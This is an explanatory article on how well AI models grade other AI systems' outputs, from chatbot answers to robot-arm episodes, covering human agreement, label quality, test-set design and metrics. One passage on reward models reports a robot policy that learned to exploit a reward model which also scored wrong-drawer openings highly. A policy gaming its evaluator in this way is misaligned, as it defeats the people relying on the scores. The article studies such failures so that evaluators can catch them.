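# How reliable AI models are as judges of other AI systems' outputs, from written answers to robot behaviour

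## What an AI judge is and what it means to call one reliable

An AI judge is an AI model that grades the output or behaviour of an AI system. The output may be an essay, a piece of code, the log of a software agent's work or a video of a robot arm closing a drawer. The judge returns a verdict, which may be success or failure, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Since 2023 developers have used judges for much of the grading that people or simple formulas used to do, and they now use the verdicts to rank models, select training data and guide training itself. People recheck few of these verdicts, so anyone who relies on a judge needs to know in advance how often it errs and in which direction. Evaluators usually find out by running the judge on outputs that already have a reference label, meaning the answer that counts as correct for the test. The label comes from people, a simulator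 or an automatic check.

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge needs the task, the output and the criteria for grading it, and sometimes it also gets a reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, two answers to an elementary arithmetic question about the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The first assistant had answered $115 and the second $295. The researchers told GPT-4 to grade the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and a few other criteria, and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict for the first answer, the second or a tie. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 instead of $280 and declared the second assistant right. When the researchers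 asked it the same question without the two answers, it got $280, so the wrong answer in the prompt had apparently misled it.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps prevent this. In a test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments. It did so in only 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers.

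AI judges commonly either compare two answers or grade a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10. Comparisons pick up small differences better, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten systems to 1,225 for fifty. Single grades avoid this growth, although Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes.

When an AI judge assesses a robot, the output it judges is a recording of the robot's attempt at a task. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes RoboJev-27B, a judge for robot arms. It is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In one published example, the robot's instruction is "Insert the colourful ring into the central wooden peg". The judge receives ten evenly spaced still frames from a camera in front of the arm, plus the last frame from an overhead camera and from one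 on the wrist. The criterion is that the robot has carried out the instruction by the end of the attempt. Dropping the ring, misplacing it, leaving the attempt unfinished or completing some other task counts as failure. The verdict is a probability of success, given without an explanation. In this example it was 0.995, and the attempt had in fact succeeded. A cut-off of 0.5 turns the probability into a yes or a no.

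Other robot judges return a grade. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 can place each frame of a video in one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%, as Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

The judge in the arithmetic example had the complete answer to work from, but the judge in the ring example had a dozen pictures of an event, and pictures can mislead. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a robot's failed attempt to put grapes in a box, in which its gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seem to sit between the jaws, but the other two views plainly show them still on the table. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and returned "success".

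Robotics has some vocabulary of its own. Manipulation means handling objects, usually with an arm and a gripper. A policy is the program or model that chooses the robot's actions, and an episode is one recorded attempt at a task (papers also write "rollout" or "trajectory"). Some episodes come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the arm by remote control, often to produce demonstrations for training. Episodes can also take place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the objects would move. Because a simulator stores the exact position of everything in the scene, it can produce the reference label itself, for example by checking how far a drawer has slid open.

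### Why judges took over from word counts and people

Automatic grading of text used to rely on counting words. BLEU and ROUGE, two long-established metrics, measure how many words and word sequences an output shares with a reference text. If the reference is "the shop opens at nine", the wrong answer "the shop opens at ten" scores high and the correct answer "doors open 9 a.m." scores close to zero. Many requests also have no reference text. For example, one of Zheng and colleagues' test questions asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

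People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive. Evaluating robots costs even more, because someone also has to put the objects back. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites the evaluation of a single policy, OpenVLA, which took more than 2,500 episodes at three institutions and over 100 hours of human labour. Earlier attempts to automate this work relied on a hand-written success rule for each task. Zhou and colleagues instead fine-tuned a VLM to answer questions such as "Is the drawer open?", using about 1,000 images of successes and failures that took under ten minutes to collect. Their setup, which used a second learned policy to reset the scene, could run about 500 episodes a day with a person on call.

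### The 2023 study

Several groups tried large language models (LLMs) as graders in early 2023. Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and ran the first systematic test of it. They compared the LLM judges' verdicts with two sets of human votes. The first set came from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. The second set was a sample of 3,000 of the first 30,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

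On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Later papers repeat these figures, which exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its preference when the two answers were swapped. These exclusions remove over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, presumably the harder ones. With everything included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. On the follow-up questions, the corresponding figures are 66% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

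GPT-4's 85% agreement with the graduate students, against 81% among the students themselves, also doesn't make it a better judge than they are. A judge can get the higher figure just by sharing the majority's preferences. Suppose that on every question nine people in ten prefer the same answer. Two people picked at random then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time.

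These numbers are out of date as measurements of a model, but the comparison has held up. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of the criteria they checked, and a single AI verdict agreed with a reviewer on 89.9%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them matched the human votes between 79% and 85% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 had reached the same top figure three years earlier. The most likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the votes themselves limit agreement, since no judge can match every vote when the voters disagree with one another.

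### Four uses, and the error that hurts most in each

Navasardyan and colleagues list four ways robotics researchers use a judge's verdicts: to rank policies, filter training data, reward a policy during training, and decide whether to retry. They add that projects typically treat the verdicts as true and seldom test the judge thoroughly first. The first three uses are just as familiar for text. In all four, a judge can pass a failed attempt (a false positive) or fail a successful one (a false negative), but the harm from these errors depends on how the verdict is used.

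A judge's errors do the most damage to a ranking when they favour some systems over others. If a judge recognises every success but also passes 20% of failures, a policy that truly succeeds 50% of the time will appear to succeed 60% of the time, and one that succeeds 40% of the time will appear to succeed 52% of the time. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same. If the judge instead passes 40% of the weaker policy's failures because most of them are near misses, that policy's apparent success rate rises to 64% and it ranks first. Something similar can happen with text when a judge prefers one system's style. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) tested a method for writing supportive replies to people in distress against a plainly prompted model. The method won 75% of comparisons with GPT-4o mini as judge, 56% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 73% with GLM-4.5 Air. All three judges put it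 ahead, but they disagreed on which of two other rivals was harder to beat.

When a judge is used to filter training data, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives. A developer collects thousands of episodes, keeps those the judge labels as successes, and trains a policy to imitate them. A false positive adds a failure to the examples the policy imitates, while a false negative discards a usable example, which matters only where successes are scarce. For this reason, *VLAW* (2026) stopped using its judge's plain yes-or-no answers, which let through too many failures, and kept an episode only when the judge assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8.

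A judge whose verdicts serve as rewards in training is called a reward model. Its false positives do more than contaminate a data set, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well. In Luo, Xu and colleagues' *CriticHack* (2026), a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but the reward model Robometer also gave high scores to attempts that opened the upper one. After training on those scores, the policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised the success rate without increasing wrong-drawer openings. Scoring a success too low is less harmful. *RoboReward* (2026) notes that it weakens the learning signal, whereas scoring a failure too high can reinforce the wrong behaviour. The worst error for a reward model is therefore a high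 score for a kind of failure that the policy can easily learn to repeat.

The fourth use is to judge success while the robot is still working. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe how a robot uses success detection to decide whether to retry a step or go on to the next. A false negative leads to a needless retry, which may undo finished work. After a false positive, the robot continues as if it had completed the step, and in a long task everything that follows may be wasted. False positives are usually worse, but this depends on the resources a retry would use and whether it would help. *RESCUE* (2026) studies this directly by restoring a robot and its policy to an earlier state and measuring whether an intervention from there leads to recovery. It reports the result in terms of the resources needed to complete the task.

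### Repeatability, agreement and correctness

A judge can be reliable in several senses. Repeatability means that it gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again. Agreement means that its verdicts match those of people. Correctness means that its verdicts match the facts, which a calculation, a program test or a sensor could establish.

An invented example shows how repeatability, correctness and agreement with people can differ. A robot tries ten times to push a plug into a socket. A meter shows that current flows after four of the attempts; in the other six, the plug stopped short. One judge returns "success" whenever the arm has reached the socket, which it did every time. This judge gives the same ten verdicts when run again, so its repeatability is perfect, but it is correct on only four attempts. People who watch the video notice four of the six failures and miss the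 two where the gap is a millimetre wide, so they agree with this judge on six attempts. A second judge matches the people's verdicts on all ten attempts, including the two they got wrong.

Which property matters depends on the task. If the goal is to please readers, as with the blog post about Hawaii, the standard is agreement with people, because there is no fact behind their preferences. Human labels are only a proxy when there is a fact to get right. They also vary in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores that nine people gave to 300 answers had an average correlation of 0.967, making them far more consistent than the votes on MT-Bench. In measurement theory, "reliability" means only repeatability, while "validity" refers to whether a measurement captures what it should. In the everyday sense, a reliable judge is one whose verdicts people can act on,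 which requires both repeatability and validity.

The properties come apart in practice too. Of the 16 judges whose repeatability Norman and colleagues measured, the small model Qwen 3 8B came first, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On JudgeBench, a test whose labels record which of two answers is objectively correct, the same model matched the label 65% of the time, the lowest figure among all 21 judges. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 96%. So judges that sit within a few points of one another on agreement with people spread over more than thirty on correctness. (The researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro included, and those might score differently with it on.)

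Using several AI judges does not ensure that their scores match human judgment. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three human annotators scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges agreed with one another far more than the humans did, but their scores followed a shared pattern that was absent from the human scores.

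## Building the test set: which outputs to include and whose labels to trust

Building a test set for an AI judge means choosing which outputs to include and whose reference labels to use. The labels matter at least as much as the outputs, because the judge's score measures only how well it matches the labels.

### Who supplies the labels

Automatic checks are the cheapest source of labels where they exist, and they always give the same output the same label. However, a simulator's success rule covers only the cases its author thought of. For example, a rule that counts a cube as stacked whenever it is directly above another cube will pass an attempt in which the gripper is still holding the cube in the air.

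Most essays and most real robot episodes have no such check, so people label them. For real robots, the labeller is often the operator who was there. In RH20T, a collection of about 110,000 teleoperated episodes, the person who recorded each episode also rated it from 0 to 9. A 0 means the robot malfunctioned, a 1 means it finished but missed the goal, and anything higher means it succeeded. An operator can walk round the table and tug at the plug, which a judge working from video cannot do. The operator's label is better as a result, but some of the judge's errors will concern facts that the cameras never captured.

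Other robot data sets come with less information about where their labels came from. The test clips released with the reward model Robometer have labels but no record of anyone verifying them, so Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed the clips by hand before adding some to FailBench. They also inspected about a quarter of the benchmark and replaced every item whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

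For written text, the choice is usually between a few experts and a larger number of crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that this choice can determine whether a judge looks good or useless. The data come from SummEval, a 2021 benchmark in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The two panels' ratings were published separately. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, rate the same summaries and correlated its scores with each panel's average. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they don't move together at all.

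The judge's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The table also compares the people with one another.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
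| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers rated consistently, so random clicking does not explain why the judge failed to match them. Each crowdworker's ratings correlate at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and on relevance they agree among themselves slightly more than the experts do. A weak judge does not explain the mismatch either, since the three experts predict the crowd's scores no better than the judge does. Narayanan also ran smaller versions of the same model, down to one with 0.5 billion parameters. Going from the smallest to the largest raised the average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

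So the crowdworkers were consistently measuring something, but not what the experts measured. The system that wrote a summary, out of 16, accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what shuffled ratings would give. The article being summarised accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, against 6% by chance. The crowdworkers apparently responded to the article more than to the summary. Narayanan also checked whether they had given one overall impression for all four criteria or had rewarded length, and neither explains the gap between their ratings and the experts'. SummEval exists to compare summarisation systems, so labels that don't distinguish between the systems are of little use, even if they are consistent.

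Researchers often estimate the reliability of a panel's average and correct the judge's correlation for the noise in that average. This would not have revealed the problem here, because both panels pass on coherence, with an estimated reliability of 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers.

Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The experts also had a second round in which they saw each other's scores, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone, so the study can't separate the effect of the procedure from that of the people. It covers one data set, one family of models and one prompt, and it would be hard to repeat because only SummEval, of the 13 resources for testing judges that Narayanan examined, allows this comparison item by item. Many of the others have just one pool of labellers or don't record who gave which rating. In machine translation, though,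 Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing who the labellers were, and a test set is more useful if it keeps each person's ratings.

### When labellers disagree

Agreement between people is the usual yardstick for a judge, and SummEval shows why each criterion needs its own. The judge's correlations with the experts on relevance and consistency are nearly the same, 0.59 and 0.61. But one expert correlates with the other two at 0.60 on relevance and at 0.93 on consistency. The judge is thus level with a human expert on relevance and far behind on consistency, where people can check the summary against the article. (The comparison slightly favours the judge, because its scores are set against the average of three people instead of two.)

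How much human raters agree also depends on whether they worked alone. In their first round, working alone, the SummEval experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That was lower than the 0.49 reached by the crowdworkers, who never saw anyone else's scores. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see each other's scores. It isn't clear from these figures whether the experts corrected mistakes or just moved towards each other's scores.

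Builders of test sets usually turn several ratings into one label by majority vote or by adjudication, in which the labellers discuss the item or a further person decides. Voting reduces independent errors. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Voting doesn't help with errors that most people share, such as overlooking a plug that has stopped a millimetre short of its socket. If one person in three notices the gap, they are outvoted, but in a discussion they can point to the video frame that shows it. However, the most confident person may prevail in a discussion. It therefore makes sense to collect independent ratings first, keep them as the human baseline, and then adjudicate to set the reference label.

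Both methods assume that each item has one correct label, but some items don't. A comment such as "only an idiot would vote for that" may count as toxic or as ordinary rudeness, depending on how strictly the rater reads the instructions, and a careful rater may find both labels defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise within a single person, so it differs from disagreement between people. Most rating tasks hide it by making the rater pick one option.

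To see what this loses, suppose that 60% of raters label a comment toxic. Perhaps 60% consider it clearly toxic and 40% clearly harmless. Or perhaps everyone finds both labels defensible and 60% happened to pick "toxic". A website that wants to remove anything a reasonable reader could call toxic should treat these cases differently, because 60% of raters accept the label in one case and 100% in the other. The recorded votes are identical. In general,

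share voting yes = share accepting only yes + (share accepting both × probability that such a person picks yes).

As long as that probability is unknown, infinitely many combinations fit the same votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that recovering what raters would have accepted requires a separate option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose when both answers are reasonable.

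This distorts the test of a judge whenever the judge and the people resolve such cases differently. A judge may accept the same labels as the people and still score badly because it tends to choose "no" where they tend to choose "yes". For the fluency of SummEval summaries, the estimated chance that a judge that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across models. On a toxicity task, the usual single-choice method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues instead compared all the labels that people and judges would accept, Mistral Small came first. In the conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judge selected by the usual method performs up to 31% worse than the one selected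 by comparing all acceptable labels.

The 31% depends partly on assumptions. The researchers asked the models for every label they would accept but had only single-choice votes from people, so they calculated what people would have accepted under a range of assumptions. The more often they assumed people would have accepted labels they hadn't chosen, the worse the usual method did. The models are also old by now, so their ranking is of little interest, but the proof doesn't depend on these assumptions or on which models were tested.

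They advise writing instructions that tell raters what to do when two labels fit. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark every label they would accept, although this may take more effort. If single-choice votes already exist, the builder can collect both kinds of rating for a small part of the test set. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

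### Labels for real robots

The most elaborate labelling of real robot episodes so far is in *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm, choosing their own scenes and tasks. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies, restoring the scene as closely as possible in between. Each run ends when the robot completes the task or time runs out. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better and explains why in writing.

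This produced 612 comparisons. To get a complete ranking to check against, Atreya and colleagues also had the evaluators score the other five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 episodes. They don't report how much time or money this took. At the pace of the OpenVLA evaluation described earlier, the episodes would take around 170 hours, not counting the time spent writing comments. To share out the work, RoboArena gives evaluators a credit for every comparison they run, which they can use to have others test their own policy.

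The evaluators' written reasons show that an instruction can leave it unclear what counts as success. In one session, both robots took an object out of a bowl and got full marks, but the evaluator preferred the one that put it on the table next to the bowl, calling this "the more natural thing to do". In another, both robots picked up a cup that they should have pushed, and got the same score. In a third, both closed a drawer "most of the way". The instructions do not specify whether a lifted cup or a nearly closed drawer counts as success, so two careful labellers could decide differently. In 11% of all comparisons, the evaluator preferred one policy even though the scores were equal or favoured the other. Sometimes the preferred policy had simply moved faster or more decisively.

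Evaluators also base the score on the most progress a policy made at any point. Taken literally, this rule gives full marks to a robot that puts a ball in a cup and then knocks the cup over. A judge such as RoboJev-27B, which is instructed to assess the state at the end of the attempt, should call the same episode a failure. The label and the verdict would then disagree even though each is correct under its own definition of success.

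Turning a partial-progress score into a yes-or-no label requires a cutoff. For their failures, Navasardyan and colleagues used only RoboArena attempts that got about a quarter or half of the way, and paired each with a success from the same scene. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) had people give partial credit to 250 robot episodes and counted only full credit as success, so an almost closed drawer is a failure. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) avoid a cutoff by using the RoboArena scores only to rank attempts at the same task. They then check whether a reward model puts each pair in the same order, excluding ties. This is a sensible way to test a judge that ranks policies, but it doesn't show whether the judge can correctly label a single attempt a success.

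Data sets also use different definitions of failure. In BotFails, people operated a robot arm through kitchen-style tasks and made mistakes on purpose, and the data set's makers marked the video frames in which something was wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues count an episode as a failure if it contains any marked frame. Under that rule, a robot that drops a spoon, picks it up and finishes the job has failed, whereas a rule based on the final state would count the episode as a success. For a fair test, the judge's prompt has to include the labellers' definition.

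### Which attempts to include

Navasardyan and colleagues sort failures by how they came about. An organic failure happens unintentionally during an attempt, whether a policy or a person is controlling the robot. A staged failure (they call it "planned") is one that someone makes deliberately or scripts. A synthetic failure is created after the recording, for example by altering the robot's path in a successful attempt or by pairing the unchanged video with a different instruction. Three quarters of the failures in FailBench are organic.

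Organic failures are the kind a judge will have to assess in use, but they are scarce. Of the 12,625 RH20T episodes eligible for FailBench, only 838 were failures. Tian and colleagues explain that robots fail in real time and can break things, which makes failures expensive to collect. Most policies also learn by imitating good demonstrations, so people who assemble data sets tend to remove the bad ones.

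Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared the effort needed to obtain failures for training a reward model in four ways. The most laborious was to guide the robot arm through a mistake by hand, put the objects back and replay the movement for the camera. Letting a policy run until it failed took roughly half the time per episode. Filming a person making the mistake with their own hands took much less effort. Scripting failures in a simulated copy of the scene took almost none once the copy existed, and the simulator also labelled them. But for testing, the researchers used only recordings of real policies running.

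Failures that are easy to produce, such as edited recordings and staged attempts, are less suitable for testing because they can show signs of how they were made. If all the failures in a test set are edited recordings and all the successes are unedited, a judge can score well by detecting the edits. Staged failures can cause a similar problem, because a person failing on purpose may fail more visibly than a policy attempting the task.

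World models, which generate video of what would happen after an action, can produce failures in bulk, but the videos need screening. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) describes a method for producing training data that changes a robot's recorded actions so that the gripper closes late or weakly, opens at the wrong moment or ends up in the wrong place. A world model then generates the resulting video. Automatic checks discard clips that do not show the intended failure, look distorted or contain movements that are physically implausible or unsafe for the arm. The check for the intended failure is necessary because a world model may generate a successful grasp even when the actions should have led to a miss. *FailureGen* (2026) handles the same problem by labelling each generated video according to what it shows and filtering out unreliable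 examples. Even after screening, generated video may look different from filmed video. A test set that uses it should therefore include generated successes as well, so that a judge can't identify failures just by recognising generated video.

Some developers check whether their synthetic failures resemble real ones. *Guardian* (2025) introduces a VLM fine-tuned to detect robot failures, along with synthetic data for training it. Its developers ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures per task by hand and found a mix of failure types similar to that in the synthetic data. This suggests that the categories are realistic, but two failures of the same type can look quite different on video. Tian and colleagues argue that altering successful runs cannot reproduce the failures that dominate in practice, in which the policy reacts to the results of its own mistakes. A policy that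 has missed a cup may go on to carry nothing to the shelf, or it may grab at the same spot again and again. In an altered successful run, the robot often continues along a sensible path in slightly the wrong place.

Judges can also take shortcuts on organic failures. PhAIL records a robot arm moving items from one bin to another, and 61 of its 67 failures in FailBench are timeouts. A judge may get many of these right just by noticing that the robot is still working when the video ends.

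The test set should deliberately include near misses, which are failures that look almost like successes, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole or a gripper that seems to hold an object it never touched. As policies improve, their obvious failures will probably disappear first, so near misses are likely to make up a growing share of the failures a judge has to catch. A test set full of dropped objects and empty grippers would therefore overstate how well the judge will do.

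Builders often remove ambiguous items because a yes-or-no test needs yes-or-no labels. FailBench leaves out attempts that its sources call "suboptimal" or "partial progress", as well as those that score 4 out of 5 in the RoboReward data. But the judge will still have to assess such attempts in use. If it is right on 85% of clear episodes and 55% of ambiguous ones, and 15% of episodes in use are ambiguous, its accuracy will be 80.5%, not the 85% measured on the test. Test sets for text have the same problem. GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench leaves out ties, and Narayanan points out that HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two widely used sets of rated answers, keep only the three ratings that agree best out of up to five. It is better to keep ambiguous items under their own label and report the judge's verdicts on them separately.

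The items should also come from several independent sources. Within a single data set, the robot, camera position, tasks and labelling procedure hardly vary, so a high score may only mean that the set is easy or familiar to the judge. Fine-tuned judges are especially likely to benefit from familiarity. Guardian, a fine-tuned judge, reached a balanced accuracy (where 0.50 is guessing) of 0.85 and 0.74 on the two FailBench sources that its developers had made. On the other eleven sources that included both successes and failures, it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general model it was fine-tuned from.

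Finally, the judge must not have seen the test items in training. This takes care, because data sets borrow from one another. RoboReward's test set contains clips from RoboArena, for example, so Navasardyan and colleagues excluded from their RoboArena sample any video that also appeared in another of their sources. Holding back individual episodes may not be enough if the judge has trained on the same policy in the same scene. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues therefore tested their reward models on two policies that were absent from the training data. The robot and the five tasks were the same in training and testing, so the result shows how well the reward models cope with new policies but not with new tasks. They also used the test set to decide how much training data to use for their later robot experiments, which is a mild form of training on the test because it favours whatever happens to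 suit those 250 episodes.

Outsiders usually can't check what a general-purpose model was trained on, so any public test set may have been in the training data, labels included. The safest items are those the test set's builder has kept private or recorded after the judge's release.

### How many items

Suppose a judge gets 80% of 300 items right. The standard error of that share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 0.023, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's true accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, in each direction, from 75.5% to 84.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so 1,200 items give about ±2.3 points. With 25 items, the margin is almost ±16 points. Navasardyan and colleagues note that robotics researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, so the recordings from one such comparison make a very weak test of a judge.

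The margin of error is wider for any part of the test set than for the whole. If 150 of the 300 items are failures and the judge passes 20% of them, its false positive rate is 20% with a margin of ±6.4 points. The PhAIL part of FailBench contains only 13 successes, so changing the verdict on one of them shifts the share of successes judged correctly by almost 8 points.

Comparing two judges takes far more items than measuring one. To tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 83%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each judge needs about

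(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600 items

if the two judges see different items. If both see the same items, fewer may do, because those that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which judge is better. Only the items on which exactly one judge is right count. If one judge alone is right on 5% of the items and the other alone on 8%, about 1,100 items are enough (2.8² × 0.13 / 0.03²). The saving depends on the judges making many of the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 30% of the items, and the requirement would be back at 2,600.

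FailBench contains a real case of this size. When Navasardyan and colleagues changed how they showed the videos to Gemini 3 Flash, the model corrected 223 of its earlier verdicts but got 160 wrong that had been right. That is a net gain of 63 out of 2,166 episodes, or 2.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than twice in a thousand tries. On a test set of 300 items, the same gain would have meant about nine more correct verdicts, which could easily have been luck.

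These formulas assume that the items are independent, but often they are not. SummEval's 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles, so a judge that misunderstands one article may misjudge all 16 summaries of it. If errors on the same article have a correlation of just 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5, and the 1,600 summaries provide only as much information as 640 independent ones. Narayanan accounts for this by resampling whole articles when calculating confidence intervals. Robot episodes from the same scene should likewise be resampled together.

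A larger test set also doesn't correct for wrong labels. If 5% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong, and the judge's errors are independent of the labellers', a judge that is right 90% of the time will appear right 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). Testing on ten times as many items would only give a more precise estimate of that 86%. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the labellers, its score will be too high instead. Once the margin of error is down to a few percentage points, the remaining budget may therefore be better spent on rechecking the labels than on adding items.

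## Choosing and computing a measure of agreement

When verdicts and reference labels are both either "success" or "failure", every item in the test set falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge answers "success" | Judge answers "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label: success | correct | false negative |
| Reference label: failure | false positive | correct |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

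- Accuracy is the share of all items that the judge gets right.
- Recall on successes is the share of successes that the judge calls successes.
- Recall on failures is the share of failures that the judge calls failures. The share it misses is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of one kind of verdict that is correct, for example the share of "success" verdicts that belong to real successes.
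- Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls.

Some papers on failure detection treat a failure as the "positive" result, so a false positive is a success wrongly flagged as a failure. Naming the class, as in "recall on failures", avoids confusion.

### When one answer is much more common

These measures can differ widely for the same judge. Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to analyse robot failures, on 30 failures and 30 successes from its developers' own data. It labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its recall is therefore 100% on failures and 6.7% on successes. The precision of its "success" verdicts is 100%, because it gave only two and both were right. Its balanced accuracy is 0.53, barely above guessing, whereas its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%.

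The 0.53 and the 80.6% are compatible. The developers' test data contain 960 failures and 244 successes, and a judge with the same two recalls would reach an accuracy there of

(960 × 1.000 + 244 × 0.067) / 1,204 = 0.811.

A program that answered "failure" every time would score 960 / 1,204 = 0.797. The close match between 0.811 and 0.806 is partly luck, because there are only 30 items of each kind, but the published score is only a point above what this program would score. ViFailback, another data set of robot failures, has 445 failures and 55 successes in its test data, so always answering "failure" scores 0.890. Its developers report 0.900 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B.

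The F1 score, which many papers report instead of accuracy, doesn't solve this. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one chosen class, and it doesn't count correct verdicts on the other class. On the 1,204 items, RoboFAC-7B's F1 would be about 0.89 if failure is the chosen class and about 0.13 if success is.

### What balanced accuracy means for a comparison of systems

Balanced accuracy also has a direct interpretation for anyone who compares systems by their success rates. If a system truly succeeds at a rate x, the judge will report

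reported rate = recall on successes × x + false positive rate × (1 − x).

So the difference between two systems' reported success rates equals the difference between their true rates multiplied by Youden's J, which is the judge's recall on successes minus its false positive rate, or equivalently 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The judge in the earlier ranking example recognises every success but passes 20% of failures, so its J is 0.8. RoboFAC-7B has a J of 0.07, so it would shrink a 10-point gap between two policies to less than a point.

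*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy for this reason, and because a judge's recall on successes and its recall on failures don't change with the mix of the two. The argument assumes the judge has the same error rates on every system. The recalls can also change if a new test set contains harder failures, rather than just more or fewer of them.

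J also doesn't measure how noisy the reported rates are. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 200 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless responses, while judge B catches 40 and wrongly flags none. B has higher accuracy (0.84 against 0.83), but Collot and colleagues consider A the better choice because its balanced accuracy is higher (0.61 against 0.60). A preserves slightly more of any difference between systems, with a J of 0.225 against 0.20, but its false alarms make the reported rates noisier. The standard error of a reported rate is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses the judge flags, which is 7% for A and 4% for B. Dividing J by √(p(1 − p)) gives 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B. To detect the same small difference between two systems, A would need about a third more responses than B.

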